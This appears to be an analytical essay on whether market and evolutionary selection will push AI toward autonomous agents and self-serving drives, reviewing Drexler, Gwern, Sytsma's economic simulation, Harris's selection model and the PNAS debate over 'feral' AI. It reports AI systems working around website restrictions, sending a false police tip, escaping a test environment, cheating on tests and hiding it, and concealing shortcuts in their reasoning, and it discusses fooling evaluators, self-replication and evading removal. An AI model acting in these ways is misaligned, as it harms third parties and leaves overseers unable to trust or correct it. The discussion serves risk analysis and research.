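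Some skills are almost impossible to learn by watching. A robot arm that moves at random hardly ever grips anything, so a program trained on records of random movements has almost no successful grips to learn from. But a program that controls the arm can repeat and refine its most promising attempts. Gwern extends the argument to choices about how long to think, which outside resources to use, and how to design the next network.

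Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always just answer questions, as a tool does. The proof holds only if the agent has learned when not to act, which a cautious customer would doubt.

The argument about learning explains how developers improve AI better than it explains which products customers will buy. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself, but the finished program could have served purely as an adviser to a human player. Gwern also counts concentrating on one part of the input as an action by the network. Almost every modern chatbot does that, including those that only answer questions, so a company can have many of the benefits the argument describes and still sell a tool.

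*Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool could lead to an agent without any competition. Someone who asks a tool for the best plan wants the plan to make good use of the available resources, and one of those resources is the AI itself. A good planning tool might therefore recommend that its owner let it act. The owner could refuse, but would know what they were giving up.

### Services and predictors

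The engineer Eric Drexler also thinks that agents are useful, but he doesn't put them at the centre of AI's future. In a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described AI as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a task that somebody wants done, using limited time and resources. Some services are agents, such as self-driving cars, and others aren't. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal about chemistry, history and human motives, but it would still only translate text. Since one service would be to develop new services, the collection could become as general as any single AI without including an AI with general goals.

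Drexler chose war as a hard test of this idea. Commanders may want AI to carry out tactics at machine speed. But strategy unfolds more slowly, and they won't want to give up their power or have a system guess what they want. He expects them to ask for several plans with different trade-offs, such as more military effect but more civilian deaths, and then choose one. By the inequality above, they should keep approving strategy because a mistake would do much more harm than the delay.

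The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes Gwern's argument about intelligence, though he agrees that people will build agents and find them useful. He estimates that 99.9% of the computation used to train a model such as GPT-3.5 went into teaching it to predict existing text, which involves no action. A little more training then turned the predictor into a chatbot. If he is right, a company that sells tools can use the same predictor as one that sells agents, so its products needn't be less intelligent.

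Developments in 2025 and 2026 have supported part of each view. Gwern was right that developers would turn predictors into agents and that learning by trial and error would become more important. In July 2025 xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the same scale as pretraining, the prediction stage, so Barak's figure of 99.9% is no longer typical.

But developers still start with a predictor and work hard to improve it. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. So an agent helped design a better predictor, as Gwern would expect. Barak could reply that the company's goal was the better predictor.

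Drexler foresaw that AI would take over AI research piece by piece, and most of the agents people use today have jobs with a definite end. He was less accurate about how general a single system would be. He doubted that it made sense to train one system on organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots, because he couldn't see what single reward would cover them all. Developers now train one model on a huge variety of tasks, using different rewards for different ones, and sell it for most kinds of office work.

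### An economy of tools and an economy of agents

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, estimates how much agents could be worth to a whole economy. The report, for the American research organisation RAND, simulates two extreme cases from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In Agent World, it can also replace them and multiply. The value of everything each economy produces, Y, is:

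Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1 − α)

K is the stock of physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, and α, which is 0.35, determines how much output depends on capital. If agents doubled the effective workforce and nothing else changed, output would rise by about 57%.

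Research raises A in both economies. Tools increase each human researcher's output by between 10% and 90%, whereas agents become additional researchers. Agent World creates agents by investing in computing hardware, and from some year between 2026 and 2030 the number of agents can grow faster than the stock of hardware.

Sytsma ran the simulation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Agent World grew by an average of 5.8% a year and Tool World by 2.0%. By 2045, Agent World was on average 3.6 times as large, but a few runs with explosive growth pulled up this average. At the median growth rates of 4.6% and 2.0%, Agent World would be only about 65% larger. Agent World grew only marginally faster than Tool World when agents made up less than a quarter of researchers. Tool World finished ahead in about 2% of the runs.

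Sytsma assumes that agents have an advantage, so the result can't confirm the third premise. In every run an agent is worth at least one average human worker, and in some it is worth ten. Sytsma calls Tool World's slower growth unsurprising because only Tool World depends on the size of the human population. Sytsma also assumes that people have solved the problems of safety and control, so the agents cause no large-scale harm, and that displaced workers find other things to do without a crisis.

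The simulation also has no competition. Firms don't choose between tools and agents, and countries don't lose ground to one another. Sytsma measures what a whole economy would give up by doing without agents, but selection depends on what each user gains by adopting one, which may be very different. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of job applications, which have become so easy to submit that many firms report receiving several times as many as before. An applicant who refuses to use AI may be at a disadvantage, even if the extra applications leave applicants and employers worse off overall.

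Conversely, a government might prefer tools for good reasons that no company would act on. Sytsma calculates that Tool World would be the better choice through 2045 if its greater safety were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current GDP, depending on how risk-averse the chooser is. Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar if the danger is human extinction. But a company that gave up agents would bear the full cost itself, while most of the benefit would go to other people.

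### How much work people have handed over

AI developers publish some of the most detailed figures on agents, mostly about their own staff. OpenAI described its experience in *Research acceleration* (2026), and The Rundown AI compares OpenAI's results with Anthropic's estimate for research. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports Anthropic's figure for code, and Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports Google's.

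| Company | What it counted | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated research tasks of two to four human hours that agents finished unaided | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| OpenAI | The same for tasks of four to eight hours | 13% in March, 35% in October |
| Anthropic | Research and development work that Claude led | Under 1% in February, 26% in August |
| Anthropic | Code contributions that Claude wrote | Over 90% in September |
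| Google | Code changes that a person still had to steer or contribute to | About 88%, reported in October |

Anthropic's figure for code measures who wrote it, while Google's measures whether a person had to help, so the two don't contradict each other. A programmer who tells an AI what to write, reads every line and asks for three revisions has delegated little more than the typing. Anthropic's figure for research is a better guide to autonomy, because "led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, though still under supervision.

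OpenAI's figures measure autonomy most directly, but researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and the mix changed during the year. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models. If checks went from half to three-quarters of these two kinds of task, the overall success rate would rise from 52% to about 66% even if the agents didn't improve.

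An agent that usually fails can still save time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and checking its work takes 20 minutes. If the researcher redoes the failed tasks from scratch, the average task takes just under two hours of human time. But if checking takes 90 minutes, the average is slightly more than three hours, and the researcher would finish sooner without the agent. Competition should therefore favour delegation first where results are quick to check and failures do no harm.

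OpenAI's researchers want agents. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have traded 40% of the team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents.

It is less certain that agents make their companies more competitive. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, according to The Rundown AI. METR thought that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research, even though AI was automating parts of it. Amdahl's law may explain some of the difference, since speeding up coding won't help much if researchers spend most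 of their time waiting for experiments or deciding what to try next.

OpenAI also shows how a company can continue work that worries its own leaders. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September the company described how it was using AI to speed up AI research. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

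Users elsewhere tend to give agents more freedom as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic studied people who used Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every action to watching for trouble, an option that the simple inequality leaves out.

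The longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in about three months, to more than 45 minutes. They grew fairly smoothly rather than jumping when new models came out, which suggests they depended on users' trust and habits as well as the models' abilities.

### What autonomy costs

Checking work can still take a lot of time even when nobody has to supervise it. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) had Google's model look for ways to speed up a large program. It worked unattended for 11 hours. Two of its changes shipped, and one result was that preparing long sessions took about 40% less time. The engineers rejected four others. Because they reviewed the changes before using them, the rejected ones wasted little more than the engineers' time.

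Mistakes do more damage if other work already depends on them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that relied on it, and that it revised 14 others.

An agent with access to the internet can also affect people who never agreed to deal with it. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government websites. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) describes a July case in which a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about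 unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable".

Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had little to lose by doing so, because the suspension covered only evaluations. It would lose much more by removing internet access from an agent that customers pay to do research online.

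The law can make owners pay for harm to others, and D. Shahidi and colleagues expect disputes over who is to blame when agents fail. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That chatbot only gave advice, so selling tools rather than agents doesn't remove liability. But a passenger can question bad advice before acting on it, and may not get that chance if an agent buys the ticket for him.

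Even an honest and careful agent can misunderstand its owner, so Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt agents sooner for tasks where they can easily state what they want. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about natural light, nearby parks and many other things that are hard to list in advance. If this is right, sellers should hand over more decisions than buyers, which researchers could test before either market settles. Shahidi and colleagues also point out that people will sometimes accept slightly worse decisions to save effort, so an agent can win customers without doing the job better than they would.

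### Lifts, trading and robotaxis

Autonomous technology can take a long time to be widely adopted. Early lifts needed an operator to control the speed, stop level with the floor and work the doors. Manufacturers began selling push-button lifts in the 1890s, but large office buildings kept their operators for another half-century. Many passengers distrusted a lift without an operator, and coordinating several busy lifts was harder to automate than moving one.

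In September 1945 about 15,000 lift operators and other building workers in New York went on strike, which showed landlords how expensive it could be to depend on people. In 1950 the manufacturer Otis installed a lift system that needed no operators in a large office building in Dallas. The industry reassured passengers with emergency telephones and stop buttons. Operators then disappeared quickly. The economist James Bessen found that, of about 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, lift operator was the only one that automation had since eliminated.

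Human approval was never practical in high-frequency trading, where prices can change in less than a thousandth of a second and a person needs about a fifth of a second to react. Gwern argues that no profitable firm in this business could keep many people in the loop, so staff may struggle to understand a fault before losses grow.

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes, which cost it more than $460 million. Its engineers had installed new software on only seven of eight servers, and the eighth started running obsolete code. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight needed a rescue within days and merged with a rival the following year.

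Automated trading continued after the disaster ended Knight's existence as an independent firm. Regulators already required brokers to have automatic limits on their orders, and they fined Knight $12 million for its inadequate controls. American exchanges now pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves too sharply. Trading programs still make their own decisions, but within limits that people set in advance.

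Driverless taxis face different limits. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. California still barred them from its freeways on 11 November 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. The company then paused freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

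Waymo was banned from the freeways despite its lower average crash rate. One reason may be that cars running the same software might all misread a roadblock in the same way, while human drivers make such mistakes individually. Gwern lists correlated failures like this among the things that could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Waymo's experience fits this so far, because the ban covered only the roads where its cars had gone wrong, and the rest of its business kept running.

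### Long tasks and the goals they need

A modern lift works all day without anyone's approval, but if a door jams, it stops and waits for an engineer. Because a machine can be autonomous in this way without being goal-directed, the other half of the third premise, that competition rewards goal-directedness, needs its own evidence.

Some of the advantage of autonomy comes from repairing errors, which matters more on longer tasks. Suppose each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins the task. A ten-step task then succeeds about 90% of the time, and a hundred-step task about 37%. If the agent can notice and repair nine out of ten failures, the success rates rise to about 99% and 90%. Repair therefore adds about nine percentage points to the short task and more than fifty to the long one.

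Repairing failures takes goal-directedness, so customers who pay for long tasks will reward goal-directedness even if they only want the finished work.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger claim that AI becomes more "driven" as developers train it to be more effective, and that longer tasks demand more initiative. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming tests by returning the expected answers. Some users reported that Claude also hid the cheating.

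These examples show initiative, but a system can show a lot of it within a narrow goal. Google's overnight run lasted 11 hours and covered a program with nearly 800 source files, but its only goal was to make that program faster, and people decided what to keep. Similarly, a builder with a three-year contract for a bridge needs to be very persistent about the bridge but doesn't need plans for the rest of the town. Long tasks clearly require an agent to keep its goal until the work is done, but they don't obviously require it to keep the goal afterwards or to care about anything beyond the assignment.

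Broader assignments are harder to contain. Hadfield and Koh mention a challenge that the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed in 2023, in which an AI agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent would have to choose products, make contracts and respond to rivals. Its goal would still come from someone else and have an end date, but the instruction rules out almost nothing the owner might object to. Hadfield and Koh compare such instructions to contracts that can't cover every situation, and they warn that we can't be sure what an agent is really optimising.

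Research on whether current models have broad, stable goals is inconclusive. Hadfield and Koh cite one study in which language models chose as if they had consistent preferences, and another that casts doubt on whether those preferences are stable. They also cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code then suggested that someone with marital problems hire an assassin. Narrow training can evidently have broad effects, so developers might produce broader tendencies than their customers are paying for.

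Researchers could test whether long tasks require broader and more persistent goals by comparing models that differ in how well they do such tasks. They could cancel a task halfway, follow it with an unrelated one, or forbid the only method that would finish it. If the models that are best at long tasks are also the most reluctant to stop, or carry old aims into new work, then demand for long tasks is probably selecting for such goals. If they stop as readily as the others, competent pursuit of assigned goals is enough, much as Drexler expected.

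Anthropic's report on Claude's unintended website actions suggests that developers who reward agents for getting past obstacles may also teach them to get past restrictions, unless the scoring penalises it. A blocked website and a broken link are both obstacles to finishing a task. Claude's habit of working around restrictions doesn't show that it had a broad or lasting goal, since it could have been trying only to finish the task it was given.

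## Selection by people, and whether it breeds self-serving AI

The fourth premise of the selection argument is that designers, buyers and governments will not offset the pressures of competition. Designers are unlikely to offset the pressure toward autonomy, because they want autonomous products and work hard to build them. But hardly anyone wants self-serving drives, and developers who find an agent working around restrictions can retrain it and have good reason to try. Conclusion B therefore requires selection to produce a trait that the people doing much of the selecting would remove if they could.

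### Darwin's three kinds of selection

Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with pigeons and farm animals because his readers already knew what breeders could do. In what he called methodical selection, a breeder wants a particular change, such as a longer beak, and mates the birds that come closest to it. In unconscious selection, people change a breed without meaning to. Darwin's example was a man who breeds from his best pointers, as generations of owners do, and so helps to alter the breed. In natural selection, nobody chooses which individuals breed.

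A developer that compares two versions of a model and releases the more obedient one is selecting methodically. Customers who stay with whichever assistant they find most agreeable are selecting unconsciously, since few of them are thinking about the next model. A program that spread from server to server without anyone deciding to run it would undergo natural selection.

Much of what markets do is unconscious selection, which can have results that nobody wanted. For example, people who liked flat-faced dogs ended up with pugs that struggle to breathe. Such by-products can do harm without serving the animal that has them, and breeding for flat faces hasn't made pugs any more inclined to defy their owners.

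### Dogs, cats and GPT-4

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". When he shows that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, he uses the minimal meaning, which includes a breeder's choices. When he predicts selfishness, he relies on what selection does in the wild, where nobody chooses. Hendrycks mentions the difference in an appendix but sets it aside on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether a population evolves, but they think it largely determines which traits evolve.

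In almost any wild habitat, an animal that protects itself and gathers resources leaves more offspring than one that doesn't, so selfishness has evolved many times. A dog that attacks people usually leaves fewer offspring, because its owners kill it or stop it from breeding. Wolves and dogs both meet Lewontin's conditions, but people have bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience.

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI is more thoroughly domesticated. People at OpenAI decided to build GPT-5 and decided when it was good enough to release, rather than GPT-4 competing in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of itself.

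This is a strong objection to Hendrycks's inference, but it doesn't show that people will choose well. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that "domesticated" should not be equated with "safe". An army could control every copy of an AI system and still breed it to kill. People bred the American Bully XL, a large and powerful dog, and some have endangered their owners.

Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if people lost control of AI's reproduction. Domestic animals go feral when they escape and breed freely, and AI would likewise go feral if it copied itself without supervision, as computer viruses do. If its copies also varied and competed for computing time and money over many generations, the two would expect the copies to evolve a drive to survive and to resist being switched off. They can't rule out that somebody will release such a system, by accident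 or on purpose.

One objection is that a clever AI might work out what its breeders want and hide the traits they would reject. Boudry and Friederich reply that this can't explain where selfishness comes from, because an AI with selfish motives to hide must already be selfish. For natural selection to explain it, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without designers ever noticing and selecting effectively against the trend. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this.

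Their reply works if selection is the only possible source of selfishness. If training produced some self-serving behaviour for another reason, the AI could protect that behaviour from the designers by hiding it.

### What training selects

Drexler has also compared AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, with closer attention to what developers select. In AI Prospects' *The Resource Frame*, which he revised in January 2026, he points out that every living animal descends from ancestors that stayed alive long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation was a condition for passing on any other trait. AI developers keep the weights that reduce errors on training tasks, the network designs that learn efficiently and the training methods that reliably give useful results, and they don't reward a system for having kept itself running.

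Failure also has different effects. An animal that dies young contributes nothing to later generations, whereas training uses a model's errors to calculate its next adjustment. There may also be no lasting individual for selection to favour. An AI service may call on dozens of models for one task and then stop running them. A company can also pool what all its copies of a model have learned and give every copy the same update, so the knowledge outlasts any particular copy.

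Drexler still sees risks in AI. Language models learn from text by people who wanted to survive and gain power, and they can imitate those people when the context suggests it. He thinks developers can change these learned patterns more easily than they could change a drive that organised everything a system did. He worries more about selection for pleasing people. Social media companies selected their algorithms for holding users' attention, and the algorithms held it in ways that encouraged addiction and polarisation.

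His account of selection fits training better than it fits the market, where whole products survive or disappear. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Many users complained that they missed the old model's warmth, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. Its warmth kept GPT-4o running longer, although nobody had trained it to survive. The model wasn't being self-serving, because users wanted it back and OpenAI agreed. It would have been self-serving if it had tried to make people dependent on it so that OpenAI couldn't retire it.

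### The exchange in PNAS

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026) describes "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios that correspond closely to domestication and ferality. According to its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, selfish replication in an ecosystem "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", even in very simple systems.

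Part of the evidence comes from Tierra, a digital world that the biologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes how self-copying programs competed there for memory and processing time, without anyone defining success. Some evolved into parasites that skipped resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from nearby hosts. The hosts evolved resistance, and then other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. These programs were far too simple to plan, so behaviour that benefits a replicator and harms others can evolve without intelligence.

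Nobody disputes what happened in Tierra, but it was an ecosystem from the start, so Müller, Steels and Szathmáry needed a reason to think that breeding could go wrong too. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reproduces their comparison with livestock. Farmers select animals for traits that don't affect people's ability to control them. Giving more milk, for example, doesn't help a cow open gates. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people and escape.

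Boudry responded in Quillette in May 2026 with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and PNAS later published a condensed version of his arguments as a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* gives the longer version. He replies that ability doesn't bring a desire to escape. Programmers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs now easily beat every grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control than before.

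A chess program can only choose moves, so it could not escape even if it had a motive to. The example supports Boudry's claim about motives but doesn't test whether people could control a capable system that had such a motive. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry and Boudry may both be right, since selection for intelligence could make escape easier without making AI want to escape.

They also disagree about what happens when control is spread among many people. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify the model, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Users might select for holding people's attention, for example, and criminals for evading filters, even if the developer selected for obedience. Boudry answers that crops and dogs have always had thousands of breeders with different tastes. This variety makes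 it less likely that all their animals will end up with the same trait. A criminal who breeds an AI for fraud is still a breeder choosing its traits, much as tobacco companies chose to make cigarettes addictive.

Boudry is right that selection by many people is still selection by people. But some traits, such as holding people's attention, can be useful to many people who select AI for different aims. A developer also can't recall a bad model after publishing its weights, because it can't delete other people's copies.

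Boudry argues that language models write deceptive text because they are good at continuing stories. A model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI might write. When developers find such behaviour, they train against it, so fewer later models inherit it. He cites Will Rinehart's observation that newer models score better on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Those scores are good evidence that developers are trying to select for better behaviour, but they don't rule out that models have also become better at passing the tests.

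In their *Reply to Boudry*, published on 2 July, Müller and colleagues discussed this weakness. They argued that breeders of complex AI can evaluate only its outward behaviour (its "phenotypic" traits) and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They added that deception could give AI leverage over people, whether the deception came from evolution or training, and that AI might use this leverage to gain the ability to replicate with variation. As evidence that the threat could be near, they cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit instructions.

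A calculation supports their worry about rare failures. If a model fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. At the same rate, a product that performs ten million tasks a day will fail about ten times a day. However, a breeder who can't see a trait isn't necessarily selecting for it. A hidden fault may remain as common as it was, unless it is linked to something the breeder rewards.

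Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders also saw only outward traits, yet they produced obedient dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genes. This is a fair reply to the claim that breeders must understand what happens inside the things they breed. But a dog doesn't know about the breeder's plans, so it can't behave well in order to be chosen for breeding. A language model, by contrast, can describe how developers test and select models, because people have written about it at length. Developers also have advantages over dog breeders, since they can run identical copies of a model through thousands of staged situations and can examine and alter its weights directly.

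Boudry also denies that language models deceive in the biological sense. When a moth's wing pattern fools a bird, the genes for that pattern become more common, but a deployed model's future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. This is a good reason to expect that deceptive answers won't automatically build up from one generation of models to the next. It is less convincing when developers use customers' ratings to train the next model. If customers give high ratings to a confident falsehood, the next model may produce more falsehoods like it, even though the feedback passes through the developer.

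The two sides disagree less about policy. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, and Boudry replies that excessive caution also does harm, such as deaths from air pollution that nuclear power would have prevented. But he endorses their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

### A model of AI that designs AI

In a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that Hendrycks's argument needed a formal model. He wanted the model to assume that people will spread the AIs that please them and can give AIs contracts that reward good work, as employers do. He doubted that people would choose ruthless AIs, since he wouldn't want a ruthless research assistant, but he allowed that it might depend on the job.

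Harris published a model in April 2026 that includes people's control over which AIs multiply, though it leaves out contracts. In the model, every AI program designs its own successors, which may be very different from it. The possible programs form a tree that grows from a single root, and no branch ever returns to an earlier design. People can't control what a program designs, but they decide how much computing power its descendants will get. That decision sets the program's fitness. The amount of program n in the next generation is:

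next yₙ = Σ Qₙₘ × fₘ × yₘ

Here yₘ is the current amount of program m, fₘ is its fitness, and Qₙₘ is the probability that m will design n as its successor. The sum covers every program in the current generation.

Average fitness can fall even if people always favour better programs, because they can only choose among the designs that exist. If every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, average fitness will fall in every generation, whatever people prefer.

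Being good at a job is also different from being good at designing successors. Suppose two programs exist in equal numbers. Program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2.

| Generations later | A's descendants | B's descendants | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| 5 | 3 | 32 | 91% |

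People gave A more computing power at first because it was better, but B's lineage took over. Harris calls a lineage's long-run growth rate its lineage exponent; A's is 1 and B's is 2. A company that chose its AI researchers, human or artificial, by their current output could make the same mistake as the people who favoured A.

Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness and produces only more copies like itself, so a good design can't disappear through bad redesign. If locked copies with a fitness of 2 make up 1% of a population in which everything else averages 1.5, they will make up half of it after about 16 generations. A developer could do something similar by keeping its old models and running them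 again whenever a new one disappoints.

It isn't enough for every program to have a fixed chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, because average fitness can still go up and down forever. Even when almost all programs approach the maximum, a few bad ones may remain. If 99.999% of ten million running programs were safe, a hundred would be unsafe, and Harris points out that one might be enough for a catastrophe.

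### When people reward appearances

High fitness is good for people only if they reward the right things. Harris considers a case in which a program can gain computing power either by being capable or by deceiving the people who evaluate it:

f = f_C + f_D

A program gains fitness f_C from real capability and f_D from deception. Harris assumes that the two can vary independently. If the conditions for reaching maximum fitness also hold, both rise to their highest reachable levels.

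For example, suppose the most capable program gets 5 fitness points for capability, and the best deception adds 3. An honest program then has a fitness of 5, and an equally capable but deceptive one has a fitness of 8. If the deceptive program starts with 1% of the population, it will have about half after ten generations. Evaluators get the capability they wanted, but they also unknowingly reward deception, so it spreads.

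The result holds only if deception brings a net advantage. Suppose evaluators give a program no computing power if they catch it deceiving them. The deceptive program's expected fitness is then 8 times its chance of escaping detection, so its fitness falls below 5 if evaluators catch it more than 37.5% of the time. Boudry's claim that developers select against deception could therefore hold for crude deception but not for subtle deception. Testing the claim requires estimating how much deception developers miss. Developers can estimate this by training some models to deceive in known ways and seeing how many their evaluators catch.

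Harris suggests basing reproduction on automated tests of performance instead of human judgement. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, as one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did, but they would gain nothing from deceiving people. Automated tests would help where they measure the result itself, such as whether a proof is correct, but less where they rely on the program's account of what it did, because a false account can fool an automated grader too.

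Google reported a clear example of selection on appearances in October 2026. According to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, the company accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning during a training run. The model discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated how much the model had improved.

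Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The penalty discouraged mentioning a shortcut, and training couldn't distinguish honest reasoning about a better method from failing to mention a bad one. Similarly, in Lo and Zhao's model, an agent's scores kept improving as it approached the wrong target.

The case shows how concealment can spread without any desire to conceal. It happened within one training run, so it isn't evidence that deception has built up over generations of models. The hidden shortcuts also didn't help the model survive or copy itself. But developers who unknowingly teach one model to hide bad behaviour will find it harder to select against that behaviour in the next model, especially if they fine-tune that model from the same weights.

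This makes domestication less reassuring. People may keep complete control over which models reproduce but lack the information to use that control well. They are more likely to select for AI that looks better than it is than for AI that wants to survive, because evaluators constantly reward AI for looking good and have little reason to reward it for surviving.

### What would make AI feral

People stop being the breeders of AI systems when copies multiply without anyone choosing them. The copies would have to obtain computing power, keep running and pass on differences that affected how well they spread, so a single escape would not be enough.

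To make the distinction between breeders and ecosystems measurable, Rana and Singh, in a letter that PNAS published on 10 July, propose assessing five properties of an AI system and the software around it:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
- whether it can vary, for instance by rewriting its own tools or merging with other models
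- whether rewards, sales, evasion or anything else makes some variants more successful
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computing, robots or other ways to act

They would also require developers of powerful agents to record each agent's descent, including its memories and tools as well as its weights. An agent would fail the release test if it could obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Developers would have to sign each variant, be able to revoke it, and test beforehand that it would shut down.

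Many ordinary programming agents already have several of these properties. They save notes between sessions, write new tools, use the internet and compete for customers. Unsupervised copying is therefore the most informative of the five properties, because without it people still decide which variants continue.

Epidemiologists measure a disease's spread by how many people each infected person infects on average, and the disease spreads if that number is above one. A self-copying agent would spread if each copy made, on average, more than one working copy before somebody removed it. If a copy needs ten days to make another and defenders remove it after five, each copy leaves an average of half a successor, and the population will die out. If defenders take twenty days, each copy leaves two, and the population will grow. Regulators could estimate both times in isolated tests and set a limit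 well below one successor per copy, because a variant that copied faster or hid better might cross the threshold.

Once a population is growing, efforts to remove it can make it harder to remove. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. Suppose each clean-up removes 99% of ordinary copies but only 90% of a rare evasive kind, and both kinds multiply at the same rate between clean-ups. If the evasive kind begins as one copy in a thousand, it will make up about half the population after three clean-ups.

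Boudry accepts this but expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Defenders have fought computer viruses for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He expects docile AI to help hunt feral AI. He thinks feral AI could threaten humanity's existence only if one system improved too quickly for anyone to respond, which he considers very implausible.

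These comparisons are only partly reassuring. Most computer viruses don't mutate, so their history tells us little about programs that could redesign themselves. Some parasites wipe out their hosts. A skin fungus that people spread around the world has probably driven about ninety amphibian species to extinction. Feral AI might also be more like a competitor than a parasite, since it would use electricity and computers that people need but might not depend on people's survival. Boudry notes that human hunters drove many large animals to extinction, though he expects feral AI to face strong opposition from domesticated AI.

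AI that designs its own successors doesn't fit neatly into either category. Boudry and Friederich argue that an intelligent system would plan its improvements, so its evolution would not be blind. Whether it would still be domesticated depends on who decides which designs to run:

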